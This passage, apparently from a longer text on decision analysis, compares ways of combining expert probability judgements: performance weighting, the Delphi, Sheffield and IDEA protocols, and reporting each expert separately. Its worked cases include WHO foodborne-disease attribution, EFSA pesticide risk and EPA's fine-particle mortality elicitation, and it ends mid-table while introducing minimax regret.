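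Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, report that only four of the 72 experts (about 6 per cent) had a calibration score above 0.05, compared with 29 per cent of experts in other studies. They suggest that this was partly because the interviews were remote and the interviewers were all new to the method. The experts with the narrowest ranges tended to be the least accurate, and Hald and colleagues note that such ranges often overlap little or not at all.

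Averaging distributions that disagree like this produces a very wide one. The equal-weight combinations were acceptably calibrated, but their average information score was 0.51, against 1.56 for the individual experts. Performance weighting raised it to 1.14, which corresponds to ranges roughly half as wide. It also reduced calibration somewhat, though only the lead panel scored below 0.05, at 0.045. Judged by the product of the calibration and information scores, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 69 per cent of 112 distinct panels by Aspinall and colleagues' count, and in 62 per cent by Hald and colleagues'. That margin is modest, given that the comparison used the same test questions that had set the weights. In 33 other studies, the figure was 97 per cent.

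The organisers used the performance-weighted results. These are some of their estimates of the percentage of cases caused by food, with 95 per cent uncertainty intervals:

| Hazard | European countries with very low mortality | African countries with high child and adult mortality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Campylobacter* | 76 (44–93) | 57 (31–77) |
| *Salmonella* (non-typhoidal) | 76 (47–94) | 46 (13–74) |
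| *Brucella* | 66 (23–90) | 44 (10–68) |
| *Shigella* | 7 (0–46) | 15 (0–52) |

Suppose a health ministry would pay for a food-hygiene programme only if food caused more than a third of cases. In the European group, the whole interval for *Salmonella* is above that threshold. In the African group, the median is above it but the interval extends down to 13 per cent, so even after weighting the experts, the ministry still has to decide how much doubt to accept.

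Hald and colleagues published all the test questions and each expert's answers alongside the combined estimates, and Aspinall and colleagues published the scores for every panel, so a reader who distrusts the weights can try others. The WHO group combined the estimates with figures for total illness, carrying the uncertainty through the calculation. Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2017), in *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, extended the same exercise to particular foods, and Sapp, Amaya and colleagues (2022), in *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, applied the method in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Rwanda. WHO used structured expert judgement again in its latest update, *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden*, which covers 2000 to 2021.

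### Consensus on a method

None of the WHO experts had to agree with the final figures. Cooke and Goossens think an elicitation should not aim for agreement at all, because scientists come to agree through research, which a few days of questioning cannot replace. They distinguish three other possible aims. A census represents the spread of opinion in a field, so an expert with unusual views may get very little weight. They quote guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission under which an outlier on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. A political consensus gives each interested group its share of the weight. In a rational consensus, which is what Cooke and Goossens aim for, the parties agree on how to combine the answers before they know the result.

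For that agreement to be rational, in their view, the method must meet four conditions:

- Reviewers can inspect all the data and reproduce the result.
- The analysts check the experts' assessments against facts.
- The scoring encourages experts to state their true opinions.
- Nobody ranks the experts before the test.

A party who later rejects the result has to show that the method broke a necessary condition of this kind, because disliking the answer is not enough. In the outbreak example, the expert who gave 5 per cent can still believe that figure is right, and say so publicly, while accepting 0.38 per cent as the figure the agreed procedure produced for the agency.

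People who commission these studies are often reluctant to give a respected expert no weight. Cooke and Goossens answer that zero weight does not mean the expert's knowledge has no value, only that other experts have already contributed it. This is plausible when an expert just misses the cut-off, but less so for the expert at 5 per cent, whose view nobody else on the panel shares. Hanea and Nane add that unweighted experts still help to set the background range. In a study of ice sheets and sea level, removing one such expert cut the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. That influence is real, but it comes from how far the expert's extreme values stretch the range, not from the expert's view of what is likely within it.

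Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weighting if the client prefers it and the equal-weight combination is acceptably calibrated. They also acknowledge that performance weighting cannot produce good results when every expert on a panel does badly. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts and every combination of them had calibration scores of about 0.0001, and re-examining the data yielded no satisfactory explanation.

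The agreement also depends on the parties accepting the test questions as relevant. If analysts cannot find suitable questions, Cooke and Goossens say that rational consensus is not possible and the study should pursue one of the other aims instead. Even with good questions, the weights are justified only if the experts who do better on the test also do better on the real question. Researchers have tried to check this by setting some test questions aside.

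## Having experts confer before they answer

The case for having experts confer is that much of their disagreement comes from problems such as misreading the question or not having seen the same evidence, which a conversation can fix before anyone combines the answers. Weighting experts by their test results does not fix these problems.

In the outbreak example, five experts put the yearly chance between 0.01 and 5 per cent, and the agency's decision depended on the pooling rule. Suppose the panel meets and finds that the expert at 5 per cent was counting any ten linked cases as an outbreak, while the others meant thousands of cases. That expert corrects the estimate to 0.4 per cent, and the arithmetic mean, median and geometric mean all fall below the threshold of 0.5 per cent. Suppose instead that this expert has read field reports the others have not seen, and that after hearing about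 them the other four raise their estimates to 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent. All three results are then above the threshold. In both cases the agency can decide without choosing a pooling rule.

Discussion will not always work so well. Hartley (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, describes Kaplan's proposal that experts agree on a single body of evidence, from which an analyst would calculate the probabilities. Hartley suspects that agreeing on the evidence could be even harder than agreeing on the probabilities, because experts can have good reasons for trusting the same data to different degrees. A meeting can reveal this kind of disagreement but may not resolve it.

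### Delphi, Sheffield and IDEA

The research organisation RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and a coordinator sends them an anonymous summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons. They answer again, and the process repeats until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is complete. Researchers have since run thousands of Delphi studies, including recent ones on the risks of AI. The name now covers many variants, so a reader has to check what the coordinator sent back and whether the experts had to agree.

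In the Sheffield protocol, which Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, the experts discuss the question directly and end with one shared distribution. Each expert first gives a distribution in private. A facilitator then shows the group all the curves and leads a discussion of the reasons behind them. Finally, the group agrees on what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and the private judgements and hearing the discussion. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, an assessment by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), stresses that the shared distribution is neither an average nor a compromise. It also cites EFSA's advice to use no more than six to eight experts.

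Experts can agree more easily when they are asked what an imaginary observer would believe after listening to everyone. An expert can still believe that the chance of an outbreak is 5 per cent while accepting that the observer would put it lower. Cooke and Goossens objected that scientists can't reach real agreement in a few days of questioning, but the Sheffield protocol only requires them to agree on a reasonable response to their disagreement.

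The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) does not require experts to agree. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues describe the steps in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability. Application and evidence for structured elicitation protocols*. The experts study the questions, give private estimates, see how these compare with the others', and discuss the differences with a facilitator. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these, usually with equal weighting. Like Delphi, IDEA collects private estimates before and after the exchange, but the experts argue with one another instead of reading a summary, and they can revise only once.

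### What discussion changed in two studies

Hemming and colleagues tried IDEA when the Australian Department of Defence was considering buying an aircraft that its forces had never flown, and wanted to know how many it would lose. The analysts asked experts how many of these aircraft Australia would lose if a foreign air force with a fleet of the same size lost a given number to aircrew inexperience. They also included test questions, 14 of which were usable, so they could score the experts before and after a two-day workshop.

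Of 113 people invited, 20 completed both rounds. The analysts excluded 11 of them from the scoring because they had looked up or already knew some of the answers, so the results come from nine people. The questionnaire linked to the sources of the answers, and some experts took these for recommended reading.

Before the discussion, the typical expert's 90 per cent intervals contained the true value for 5 of the 14 questions (36 per cent). The intervals from the equal-weight average of the nine experts' distributions contained it for 13. After the discussion, eight of the nine experts' intervals contained more true values, typically two or three more, though six of the nine experts still had calibration scores below 0.05. The intervals from the equal-weight average again contained 13.

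Averaging therefore improved calibration far more than discussion did. After the discussion, the average's combined score for calibration and information rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.49. Performance-weighted combinations had scored between 0.55 and 0.71 before the discussion, but all scored lower afterwards, mainly because the experts had widened their ranges. The first round was done with an email and a spreadsheet, and an agency that only wanted a well-calibrated average could have stopped there.

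The workshops had other benefits that these scores don't measure. Some experts had been unsure which quantity was the numerator in a ratio question, and one question about the aircraft had two equally valid readings, so the organisers split it in two. The discussions also produced a list of more than 207 factors that could raise or lower losses. On the questions about the aircraft, seven of the nine experts gave narrower ranges after talking, but nobody can yet tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

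Even the improvement in individual scores may not be entirely due to discussion. Between rounds, the organisers replaced the confusing ratios with plain numbers, and experts might have done better on a second attempt anyway.

Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017), in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, looked at how discussion changes experts' confidence. They interviewed people who knew two bays in New Zealand about threats to fisheries, aquaculture, recreation and biodiversity. The experts scored the impact of each threat from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the benefit is no longer available to people), with a range and a best estimate. They then debated the threats in a workshop and scored them again individually. Singh and colleagues had set out four possible results:

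| | Ranges become narrower | Ranges become wider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Best estimates move closer** | groupthink, in which members stop criticising one another | misunderstandings clear up, and experts see reasons for doubt |
| **Best estimates move apart** | the group splits into confident camps | the debate shakes everyone's confidence |

The 14 experts who took part in both stages moved closer together and became less sure. Their best estimates moved towards the group's average by 0.04 to 0.08 on the scale, depending on the subject, and their ranges widened by 0.09 to 0.16. Some of the convergence came from agreeing on terms. In the interviews, experts had named farming, forestry or land clearing as the main threat, often because all three wash sediment into the sea. In the workshop they agreed to call the threat sedimentation, which became the top-ranked risk for both fisheries and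 biodiversity. The recreation experts, who had not thought that activities on land were important, moved sedimentation into their top five after hearing from the others.

This is evidence against groupthink in its usual form, where people become surer as they come to agree. It does not rule out pressure to conform, because an expert could move towards the group's estimate while widening the range to include what others had said. The study also had no true values to check the estimates against, so it cannot show that the new ones were better. Singh and colleagues point out that they had no control group and that extra time to think could explain some of the change. The fisheries results come from only two experts.

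### Pesticides in European food

EFSA has used the Sheffield protocol for several assessments, including *Dietary reference values for sodium*. Anastassiadou, Choi and colleagues (2021) used it with an explicit regulatory threshold in *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides*. They assessed whether people in ten European populations had eaten too much of 47 pesticides between 2016 and 2018. These pesticides block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need to switch off their signals.

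The measure was the margin of exposure, which is the dose that caused no observed harm in toxicity studies divided by the dose people take in. A larger margin is safer. EU member states had agreed to consider further regulation if the margin fell below 100 at the 99.9th percentile of exposure, the level that only one person in a thousand exceeds. The figure of 100 is the product of the usual safety factors of ten for differences between species and ten for differences between people.

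A computer model put the margin below 100 in eight of the ten populations. The lowest was 51.6, for Italian adults, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.5 to 266. But the model's assumptions were cautious. Where there were no data on how much of a pesticide is lost in processing, the model used a loss of zero. It also used only 57 measurements of one pair of pesticides in olives grown for oil, of which one was 4.9 milligrams per kilogram and none of the others was above 0.08. Without that sample, the margin for Italian adults rose to 212. Experts therefore had to judge how far the model was wrong to decide whether exposure had crossed the threshold.

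Six toxicologists and six exposure experts identified 35 sources of uncertainty. For nearly all of them, they estimated the factor by which the margin for Italian adults would change if perfect information removed the uncertainty. A factor above 1 meant that people were safer than the model indicated. The experts answered privately and then met to agree on a range for each source. They thought that complete data on food processing would multiply the margin by between 2 and 10, far more than resolving any other uncertainty. Resolving some uncertainties would lower the margin; including the foods that the model had left out, for example, would lower it, possibly by more than 20 per cent.

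The experts then judged the combined effect of all the uncertainties in their own field. For toxicology, five experts privately gave bounds, a median and quartiles for the combined factor, *f*. When they met, the facilitator chose three new values of *f*, mainly where their private probability curves differed most, and asked how likely the true value was to lie below or above each one. The facilitator did not ask them to agree on a median, because each expert might have defended the one they had already given. The group also agreed that *f* was almost certainly between 0.5 and 2.

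Software turned these judgements into a beta distribution, a flexible curve between two limits. Here its height at each value of *f* is proportional to

(*f* − 0.5)^(α − 1) × (2 − *f*)^(β − 1),

where α and β control its shape. The best fit had α = 3.39 and β = 5.60, but the experts did not all accept it as their consensus. The facilitator continued by email in the manner of a Delphi study. Three experts proposed alternatives, and the facilitator added a curve meant to reflect the range of the others, with α = 3.15 and β = 4.60. Everyone considered this curve reasonable and it received the most preferences, so it became the consensus. The published parameters imply the following percentages:

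| | Agreed in the meeting | First fitted curve | Final curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that *f* is below 0.8 | 10 per cent | 13 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Chance that *f* is below 1 | 45 per cent | 42 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Chance that *f* is above 1.2 | 30 per cent | 28 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Median of *f* | not asked | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The final curve has a 90 per cent interval from about 0.72 to 1.54. It fits the group's judgements less well than the first curve did, and it gives a more optimistic estimate of safety. It was built to reflect the range of several other curves and then chosen by counting preferences, which looks a lot like the compromise that the protocol is supposed to avoid. The difference between the two curves was small compared with the possible tenfold effect of food processing, and the analysts repeated the calculation with the first curve to check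 how much the choice mattered.

To combine the judgements, the analysts multiplied the model's margins by random draws from the exposure and toxicology curves. For example, an exposure factor of 2 and a toxicology factor of 1.1 would raise the margin for Italian adults from 51.6 to about 114. The share of results below 100 gave a provisional probability for each population, which the experts then adjusted for anything the calculation had left out.

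At this stage, one exposure expert noticed that the olive sample and the missing processing data affected the results for Italian adults much more than those for the other populations. The correction for Italians would therefore be too generous for the others. The team ran new calculations and gave them to everyone, so all the experts could take this into account in their final judgements.

The experts concluded that exposure was within the threshold for all ten populations, but their certainty varied. They were more than 90 per cent certain for two of the four adult populations and more than 85 per cent certain for the other two. Their certainty was between 67 and 90 per cent for two populations of children and two of toddlers, between 60 and 90 per cent for Danish toddlers, and between 50 and 90 per cent for French children. A regulator who wanted to be 90 per cent sure could therefore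 be so for only two populations.

These percentages also exclude any indirect effect of other pesticides, which may disable the enzyme through oxidative stress, because there was too little evidence to judge the size of that effect. All 12 experts were also authors of the assessment. They knew the model's weaknesses better than outsiders would, but they were judging their own work, and discussion within the group was unlikely to expose a mistake they all shared.

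### Dominance, conformity and lost dissent

People often worry that the most senior or forceful person in a meeting will decide the result. Hartley describes a study of about 110 life scientists by Burgman and colleagues, which found that seniority was not a good guide to accuracy. The scientists' ratings of one another closely matched their ratings of themselves, and both followed age, experience and qualifications. None of these predicted how accurately the scientists answered technical questions. A group that defers to its most respected member may therefore lose accuracy.

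Delphi addresses deference most directly, because experts can't defer to a professor if they don't know which answer is the professor's. But this also stops them from cross-examining the professor. Sheffield and IDEA rely on private first estimates, which commit each expert to a view before anyone speaks, and on a facilitator who draws out quieter members. Hemming and colleagues felt their workshops produced better discussion than remote exercises but made personalities harder to manage.

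Pressure to conform can also come from the group as a whole. In IDEA, an expert can stay silent in the meeting and still write down a different number afterwards, though the meeting may have influenced it. Sheffield is more exposed to this pressure because the experts settle the final distribution in front of each other. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of two elbow operations, the facilitator guarded against this by calculating the equal-weight average of the private distributions and keeping it hidden from the experts. The facilitator would have noticed if the group had settled on a distribution much narrower than this average without good reason. This check can catch false confidence, but it would miss a consensus distribution that is suitably wide but centred on the wrong value.

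A consensus can also hide a minority view that ought to change the decision. Suppose that nobody on the outbreak panel has misread the question, and that after meeting, four experts put the chance at 0.3 per cent while the fifth still says 5 per cent. If the group reported 0.3 per cent as its consensus, the agency would not pay for the precautions. But a rational impartial observer would not be certain that the fifth expert was wrong. If the observer gave that expert even a 10 per cent chance of being right, the overall probability would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77 per cent, which is above the threshold. Any chance above about 4 per cent would be enough to justify the precautions. A group that follows the Sheffield protocol properly should therefore include the dissent in its distribution, and the agency should use the mean of that distribution rather than its most likely value.

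IDEA keeps the dissent automatically, because the fifth expert's estimate gets a fifth of the weight in the average. On these figures the average is 1.24 per cent, so the agency acts. But the estimate gets that weight whether or not the others found good reasons to reject the expert's argument. The average alone also doesn't show whether one expert is alarmed or all five are slightly worried.

Hartley notes another drawback of reaching a consensus in a meeting, which is that nobody can rerun it with different weights or without one of the experts, as they can with a mathematical combination. If the analysts publish the private distributions and reasons along with the consensus, readers can at least see which views the group set aside and why.

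## Reporting each expert separately

The approaches described so far all give the agency a single distribution. Granger Morgan and David Keith doubt that it should want one. They interviewed climate scientists about how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet and published the answers in 1995, a year before Keith's warning about combining experts. Morgan would rather use such answers to show the range of expert judgement.

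### Averages that nobody believes

Suppose two toxicologists estimate how many deaths a pollution limit would prevent each year. One is sure the number is between 0 and 20, and the other is sure it is between 100 and 120. If the analyst averages their figures at each quantile, the result runs from 50 to 70, which both experts rule out. The analyst can instead average their probabilities, giving each range a 50 per cent chance. This preserves both opinions, but the mean is 60 deaths, which neither expert thinks possible.

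Morgan objects most firmly to combining experts' distributions before feeding them into a non-linear model, in which the output does not change in proportion to the input. Suppose one expert is sure that a pollutant does no harm below 4 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and another puts the no-effect level at 12. Their average is 8. If a city at 6 micrograms is considering a cut to 5, the first expert expects fewer deaths and the second expects no change. A model that uses the average predicts no change, which matches only the second expert's view. In a city at 10 micrograms that is considering a cut to 9, the same model predicts the full benefit, which matches only the first expert's view. Running the model once for each expert and then averaging the results gives half the benefit that the first expert expects in each city.

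Morgan's rule is stricter than the mathematics requires. If the experts disagree about only one input, and the analyst averages their probabilities rather than their values, the pooled distribution gives the same result as averaging the separate runs. But if they disagree about both the slope and the no-effect level, an analyst who pools each input separately will sometimes pair one expert's steep slope with another's low no-effect level, a combination that perhaps nobody on the panel believes in.

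### Twelve experts on fine particles

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported experts separately in a large study of PM2.5 (airborne particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across). In several of EPA's major air-pollution analyses, prevented deaths made up 85 to 95 per cent of the monetary value of the benefits (EPA stopped assigning monetary values to these benefits in 2026). In 2002 the National Research Council advised EPA to describe the uncertainty better, using formal expert elicitation where data were limited or conflicting.

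The consultancy Industrial Economics carried out the study with staff from EPA and the White House budget office, and reported the results in *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006). The panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one expert in medicine, chosen mainly through nominations by other researchers. The experts met in January 2006 to discuss the evidence and the draft questions.

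Over the next three months, interviewers spent about eight hours with each expert. They first asked how particles might kill, which studies mattered, what could have biased those studies, and how likely it was that particles cause deaths at all. The main question was by what percentage yearly deaths among adults would fall if the average yearly concentration of PM2.5 in the United States fell by 1 microgram per cubic metre. Each expert chose the shape of the curve relating concentration to deaths, then gave 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent quantiles for its slope. Software drew the distribution as the expert answered, and the expert adjusted it until it matched the views they had expressed during the day.

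In June the team reconvened the experts and showed them everyone's answers without names. It did not try to bring them to a consensus. Anyone who wanted to change an answer could do so privately, with written reasons. Four experts made changes, but only one altered any quantiles, and the effect on the results was minimal.

Industrial Economics drew a box plot for each expert, labelled with a letter from A to L. A dot marked the median, the box ran from the 25 to the 75 per cent quantile, and lines extended to the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles. The medians ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 per cent fewer deaths per microgram. Below each box was the expert's probability that particles cause deaths. The experts could either include their doubt about causation in the distribution or keep it separate:

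| Treatment of doubt about causation | Experts | Probability that particles cause deaths, in the same order (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept separate | E, L, B, D, I, G, K | 99, 99, 98, 95, 95, 70, 35 |
| Included in the distribution | F, C, J, A, H | 100, 99, 99, 95, 90 |

Ten of the twelve experts therefore put the probability of causation at 90 per cent or more. But Expert L's estimate was 99 per cent at 18 micrograms per cubic metre of air and 75 per cent at 7 micrograms, so only nine experts gave 90 per cent or more at the lower concentration.

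The medians make the panel look more united than it was. Expert K gave a 65 per cent chance that particles cause no deaths. Including that chance in the distribution makes its median zero, whatever slope Expert K expected if the link is real. Expert G gave a 30 per cent chance of no effect, which lowers the median to the 29 per cent quantile of the distribution that assumes a causal link. For an expert who was 95 per cent sure of causation, the median falls only to the 47 per cent quantile.

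The experts also drew on much the same evidence, mainly two long-running cohort studies, one from the American Cancer Society and the other covering six US cities. The panel included C. Arden Pope and Douglas Dockery, who had led the analyses that Industrial Economics plotted beside the experts' boxes for comparison. Because of this overlap, twelve boxes in roughly the same place do not amount to twelve independent findings.

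### What each answer means for a decision

Industrial Economics pointed out that the distributions are directly comparable only when an analyst applies them all to the same policy. Suppose a rule would lower PM2.5 by 1 microgram in a region where the air averages 18 micrograms and 100,000 adults die each year. Using medians as stand-ins for averages, the experts' answers imply roughly these benefits:

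| Expert's view | Deaths prevented each year |
| --- | --- |
| Certain of causation, with the lowest median (0.7 per cent) | 700 |
| Certain of causation, with the highest median (1.6 per cent) | 1,600 |
| 70 per cent sure of causation, with a median between these two | 490 to 1,120 |
| 35 per cent sure of causation, with a median between these two | 245 to 560 |

If the rule costs what EPA would pay to prevent 200 deaths, it is worthwhile on every expert's estimate, and if it costs what EPA would pay to prevent 2,000, it is worthwhile on none. In either case, nobody has to decide which expert is right. If it costs what EPA would pay to prevent 600 deaths, it is worthwhile according to the experts who are nearly certain of causation, but not according to Expert K. Reporting the cost at which the decision would change under each expert's estimate lets EPA see whether the disagreement matters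 for this rule.

*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) collects the opinions of six reviewers of the study, including Morgan. One of them, the risk analyst Warner North, wanted calculations of this kind for all twelve experts, or at least for Experts E and K, whom he saw as the extremes. He also wanted to know the value of further research, given the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. Box plots of slopes don't show either the calculations or the value of research.

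### Other panels on the same question

EPA had first tried the method in a smaller pilot, *An Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2004), for which Industrial Economics interviewed five experts for six to eight hours each, without workshops. Their median estimates for long-term exposure ranged from about zero to 0.7 per cent more deaths per microgram. All five gave at least a 5 per cent chance that there was no causal link. One thought there was a level below which exposure had no effect, somewhere between 4 and 15 micrograms and most likely 12. Another expected the effect to shrink until it was too small to observe.

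The lowest median in 2006 was about as high as the highest in the pilot. The questions differed slightly, since the pilot treated long-term and short-term exposure separately and left out accidental deaths. Industrial Economics attributed the change mainly to new research, including a follow-up of the six-cities study, but said the different panel might also have contributed. Reporting each expert separately shows the range of views on one panel at one time, and a later panel's views can fall mostly outside that range.

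*Uncertainty in mortality response to airborne fine particulate matter* (Tuomisto, Wilson and colleagues, 2008) reports a study that put similar questions to six European air-pollution experts but used a different method. The study was done in connection with the Kuwaiti oil fires, for Harvard University and the government of Kuwait, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) date it to 2004 and 2005. The analysts scored the experts on 12 test questions and found significant differences in performance. Weighting the experts equally gave acceptable results, but weighting them by performance did better.

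The European experts mostly agreed with published studies on the best estimate for deaths from all causes. They disagreed more about how soon the deaths follow exposure and which kinds of particle are most toxic. These differences could matter a lot to a regulator choosing between limits on traffic and limits on power stations, but they would hardly show in a plot of the overall effect.

Their ranges were several times wider than the statistical intervals in the most cited studies. Those intervals mainly reflect sampling error, so an expert who also worries about bias should give a wider range. In the American study, nearly all the experts' ranges were wider than the published ones, which Industrial Economics took as a sign of success. *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact*, a journal article on the same study, also describes more uncertainty than EPA's analyses then allowed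 for, and potentially larger central estimates. But the reviewer Douglas Crawford-Brown thought the ranges were only marginally wider than those of the two main studies, and suspected that the experts had stayed too close to published intervals. The American study had no test questions to check whether he was right.

### A no-effect level and a legal limit

In this debate, "threshold" can mean either a biological no-effect level, below which particles cause no deaths, or a legal limit, above which the law requires action. If scientists knew there was a no-effect level, a government could set the legal limit there and prevent all deaths from particles. If there is no such level, any achievable limit will leave some deaths, and the government has to decide how many are acceptable given the cost of preventing them.

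Expert K was the only one of the twelve to build a no-effect level into his curve, and he was only 50 per cent sure that it existed. If it did, he gave an 80 per cent chance that it was at or below 5 micrograms and a 20 per cent chance that it was between 5 and 10. Overall, he therefore gave a 10 per cent chance of a no-effect level above 5 micrograms and no chance of one above 10, so in polluted air his doubt about causation mattered far more than his threshold did. Three other experts gave modestly different estimates above and below some concentration, but they still estimated an effect at the lower levels.

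John Evans, another reviewer, thought the evidence was too weak for anyone to be an expert on where a no-effect level for a whole population might lie. North saw some value in the elicitation because it could help explain to Congress and the public that harm has no sharp threshold. But he did not want EPA to defend a national air-quality limit in court with the study as a principal basis. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) similarly describes experts' judgements as a possible addition to other kinds of evidence.

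EPA had commissioned the study only to describe the uncertainty in its benefit estimates. The agency announced its decision on new PM2.5 limits on 21 September 2006, the date on the study's final report. Even with a perfect estimate of the number of deaths at each concentration, EPA would still have had to decide how many to accept.

### How to draw the disagreement

All six reviewers praised the study, but they disagreed about how to present doubt about causation. Industrial Economics had put the experts who kept that doubt separate from their estimates on one chart and those who included it in their estimates on another. Morgan found it hard to compare experts across the two charts and wanted all twelve on one. He suggested drawing every box on the same basis and printing each expert's probability of no effect underneath.

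That would require each expert to give the two judgements separately, but five had already combined them. David Stieb of Health Canada thought the interviewers should have insisted on separate answers, because nobody could now separate the combined ones. Evans preferred to keep the two judgements combined. Crawford-Brown liked giving the experts a choice, though he wanted some to answer both ways as a check. He also recommended combining the two judgements for benefit calculations, though some experts objected.

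A simple test can check whether the experts who combined the judgements did so consistently. Expert H gave a 10 per cent chance of no causal link. If his distribution included that chance, at least 10 per cent of it was at zero, so his 5 per cent quantile should have been zero. Analysts could run this test during the interview, while the expert can still correct the answer.

Leaving an expert's doubt about causation outside the box can mislead a reader badly. Morgan noticed that Expert G had the narrowest distribution but cited the fewest studies, while Experts A and B had the widest and cited nine and ten. Yet Expert G was one of the two experts with the most doubt about causation. His box was narrow because it showed only what he expected if particles do cause deaths and left out the 30 per cent chance he gave that they don't.

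The shape of a box can also be puzzling. Stieb quoted Expert B's 5, 25 and 50 per cent quantiles for one range of concentrations as 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. This puts 20 per cent of the probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and 25 per cent in the much wider gap between 0.5 and 1.2. The average probability density was therefore nearly twice as high in the lower range, so the distribution had more than one hump. Morgan thought that Expert B probably did not intend this and suggested asking him.

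But it may not have been a mistake. According to Stieb, Expert B had lowered his 25 per cent quantile to allow for a real effect of sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, and had lowered the 5 per cent quantile further for other possible confounding. Someone who thinks sulphur dioxide may account for many of the deaths could reasonably believe in two separate clusters of values. A reader can't tell from the plot whether an expert made a mistake or holds such a belief, so Morgan wanted a discussion of the main disagreements beside it. He asked, for example, why Expert E's range barely overlapped with most of the others', and whether the experts had read the same science differently or held different views of the biology.

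### Who combines the answers?

The most obvious objection to separate reporting is that an official with one decision to make will still have to combine the answers, probably informally, by looking at twelve boxes and settling on a figure somewhere in the middle. Evans, a co-author of the European study, made a version of this point in a postscript to his review. Some experts know the science well but are much worse than others at expressing their uncertainty as probabilities. Without test questions to identify them, he warned, they may have too much influence on any combination, "whether formal or informal".

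The number of experts on each side of a threshold does not show which side is more likely to be right. In the outbreak example, three of the five estimates were below the threshold for paying for precautions and two were above it, which looks like a vote of three to two against paying. But Morgan chooses experts to cover all the main schools of thought, and says that the aim is not a statistically representative sample of opinion. A school with one member on the panel may have hundreds of followers or only a few, and the size of its following does not show how likely it is to be right either.

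North agreed with the study team's decision not to use test questions, and thought it inadvisable to merge the experts' judgments into a composite distribution. He worried that officials would use the numbers without the scientific reasoning behind them. Officials can do that with separate numbers too, though a single pooled curve makes it easier.

Even so, Industrial Economics had calculated an equal-weight average to test each expert's influence, and found that no individual changed the pooled result by more than 8 per cent. North did not find this test very instructive, and the arithmetic supports his view. Removing one of twelve equally weighted experts changes the average by one-eleventh of the gap between that expert's estimate and the average. An expert whose estimate was only an eighth of the panel's average, or nearly twice it, would therefore change the average by just under 8 per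 cent. The test shows that no single expert dominated the average, but the experts could still have disagreed very widely.

*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield, 2004) records that the reviewers of the pilot had already argued about how to pool the experts' judgements. Several would have preferred not to combine them at all. Morgan wanted EPA to use each expert's judgements separately in its analysis, and feared that combining them would lose the extremes if only a few experts had wide distributions. Chris Frey similarly objected that averaging the experts' values might give a result none of them could accept, and recommended a mixture, which averages their probabilities.

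Crawford-Brown gave an example with two imaginary experts estimating a quantity between 0 and 1. Filling in the gaps between his figures with straight lines gives these results:

| | 10 per cent quantile | Median | 90 per cent quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First expert | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Second expert | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Average of the values | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

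Averaging the values gives a range about 15 per cent narrower than averaging the probabilities, because it partly cancels the disagreement. The difference would be greater if the experts disagreed more.

Crawford-Brown preferred to take each expert's distribution through the whole benefit analysis and combine only the results. This would avoid creating what he called a "fictitious individual" whose beliefs match nobody's. Industrial Economics favoured the same approach in its pilot report and warned against using its own combined distribution directly in policy analysis. To produce that distribution, it had to convert the answers of the two experts with more complicated curves into a form it could average, and the result depended on the assumptions it made.

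Reporting each expert separately seems the best answer to the objection. The official sees what each expert's view would mean for the decision, with the reasons, and can compare it with a pooled result whose rule the analysts have stated. When every expert supports the same decision, the official doesn't need the pooled result. When they support different decisions, separate reporting shows which scientific question divides them. In the example of the rule whose cost is treated as equivalent to 600 deaths, the experts are divided mainly over whether particles cause deaths at all, and the official still has to decide how much weight to give Expert K's doubts.

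## Choosing a threshold without an agreed probability

An official with twelve separate answers does not have to decide how much weight to give each expert if one action is acceptable whichever expert is right. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) build a method on this idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. When the parties cannot agree on a prediction, Lempert and colleagues start with the possible actions and ask which would do reasonably well in all the plausible futures, rather than predicting the future first and then looking for the best action, as analysts usually do. People with very different forecasts can then agree on an action, each for their own reasons.

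Preparing for one predicted danger can fail even when the prediction is nearly right. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. A pandemic did come, but the government had not planned for a disease that people spread before they have symptoms.

### Worst case and regret

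The simplest rule of this kind is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. In the outbreak example, the precautions cost 1 unit whichever expert is right. Going without them has an expected cost of 10 units if the most pessimistic expert is right, so the agency takes the precautions.

Under a second rule, minimax regret, the agency compares each option with the one it would have chosen if it had known which expert was right. For each expert, an option's regret is its cost if that expert is right minus the cost of the best option in that case. The agency chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Lempert and colleagues take the idea from the statistician L. J. Savage.

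| Expert's estimate | Cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting | Regret from acting | Regret from not acting |
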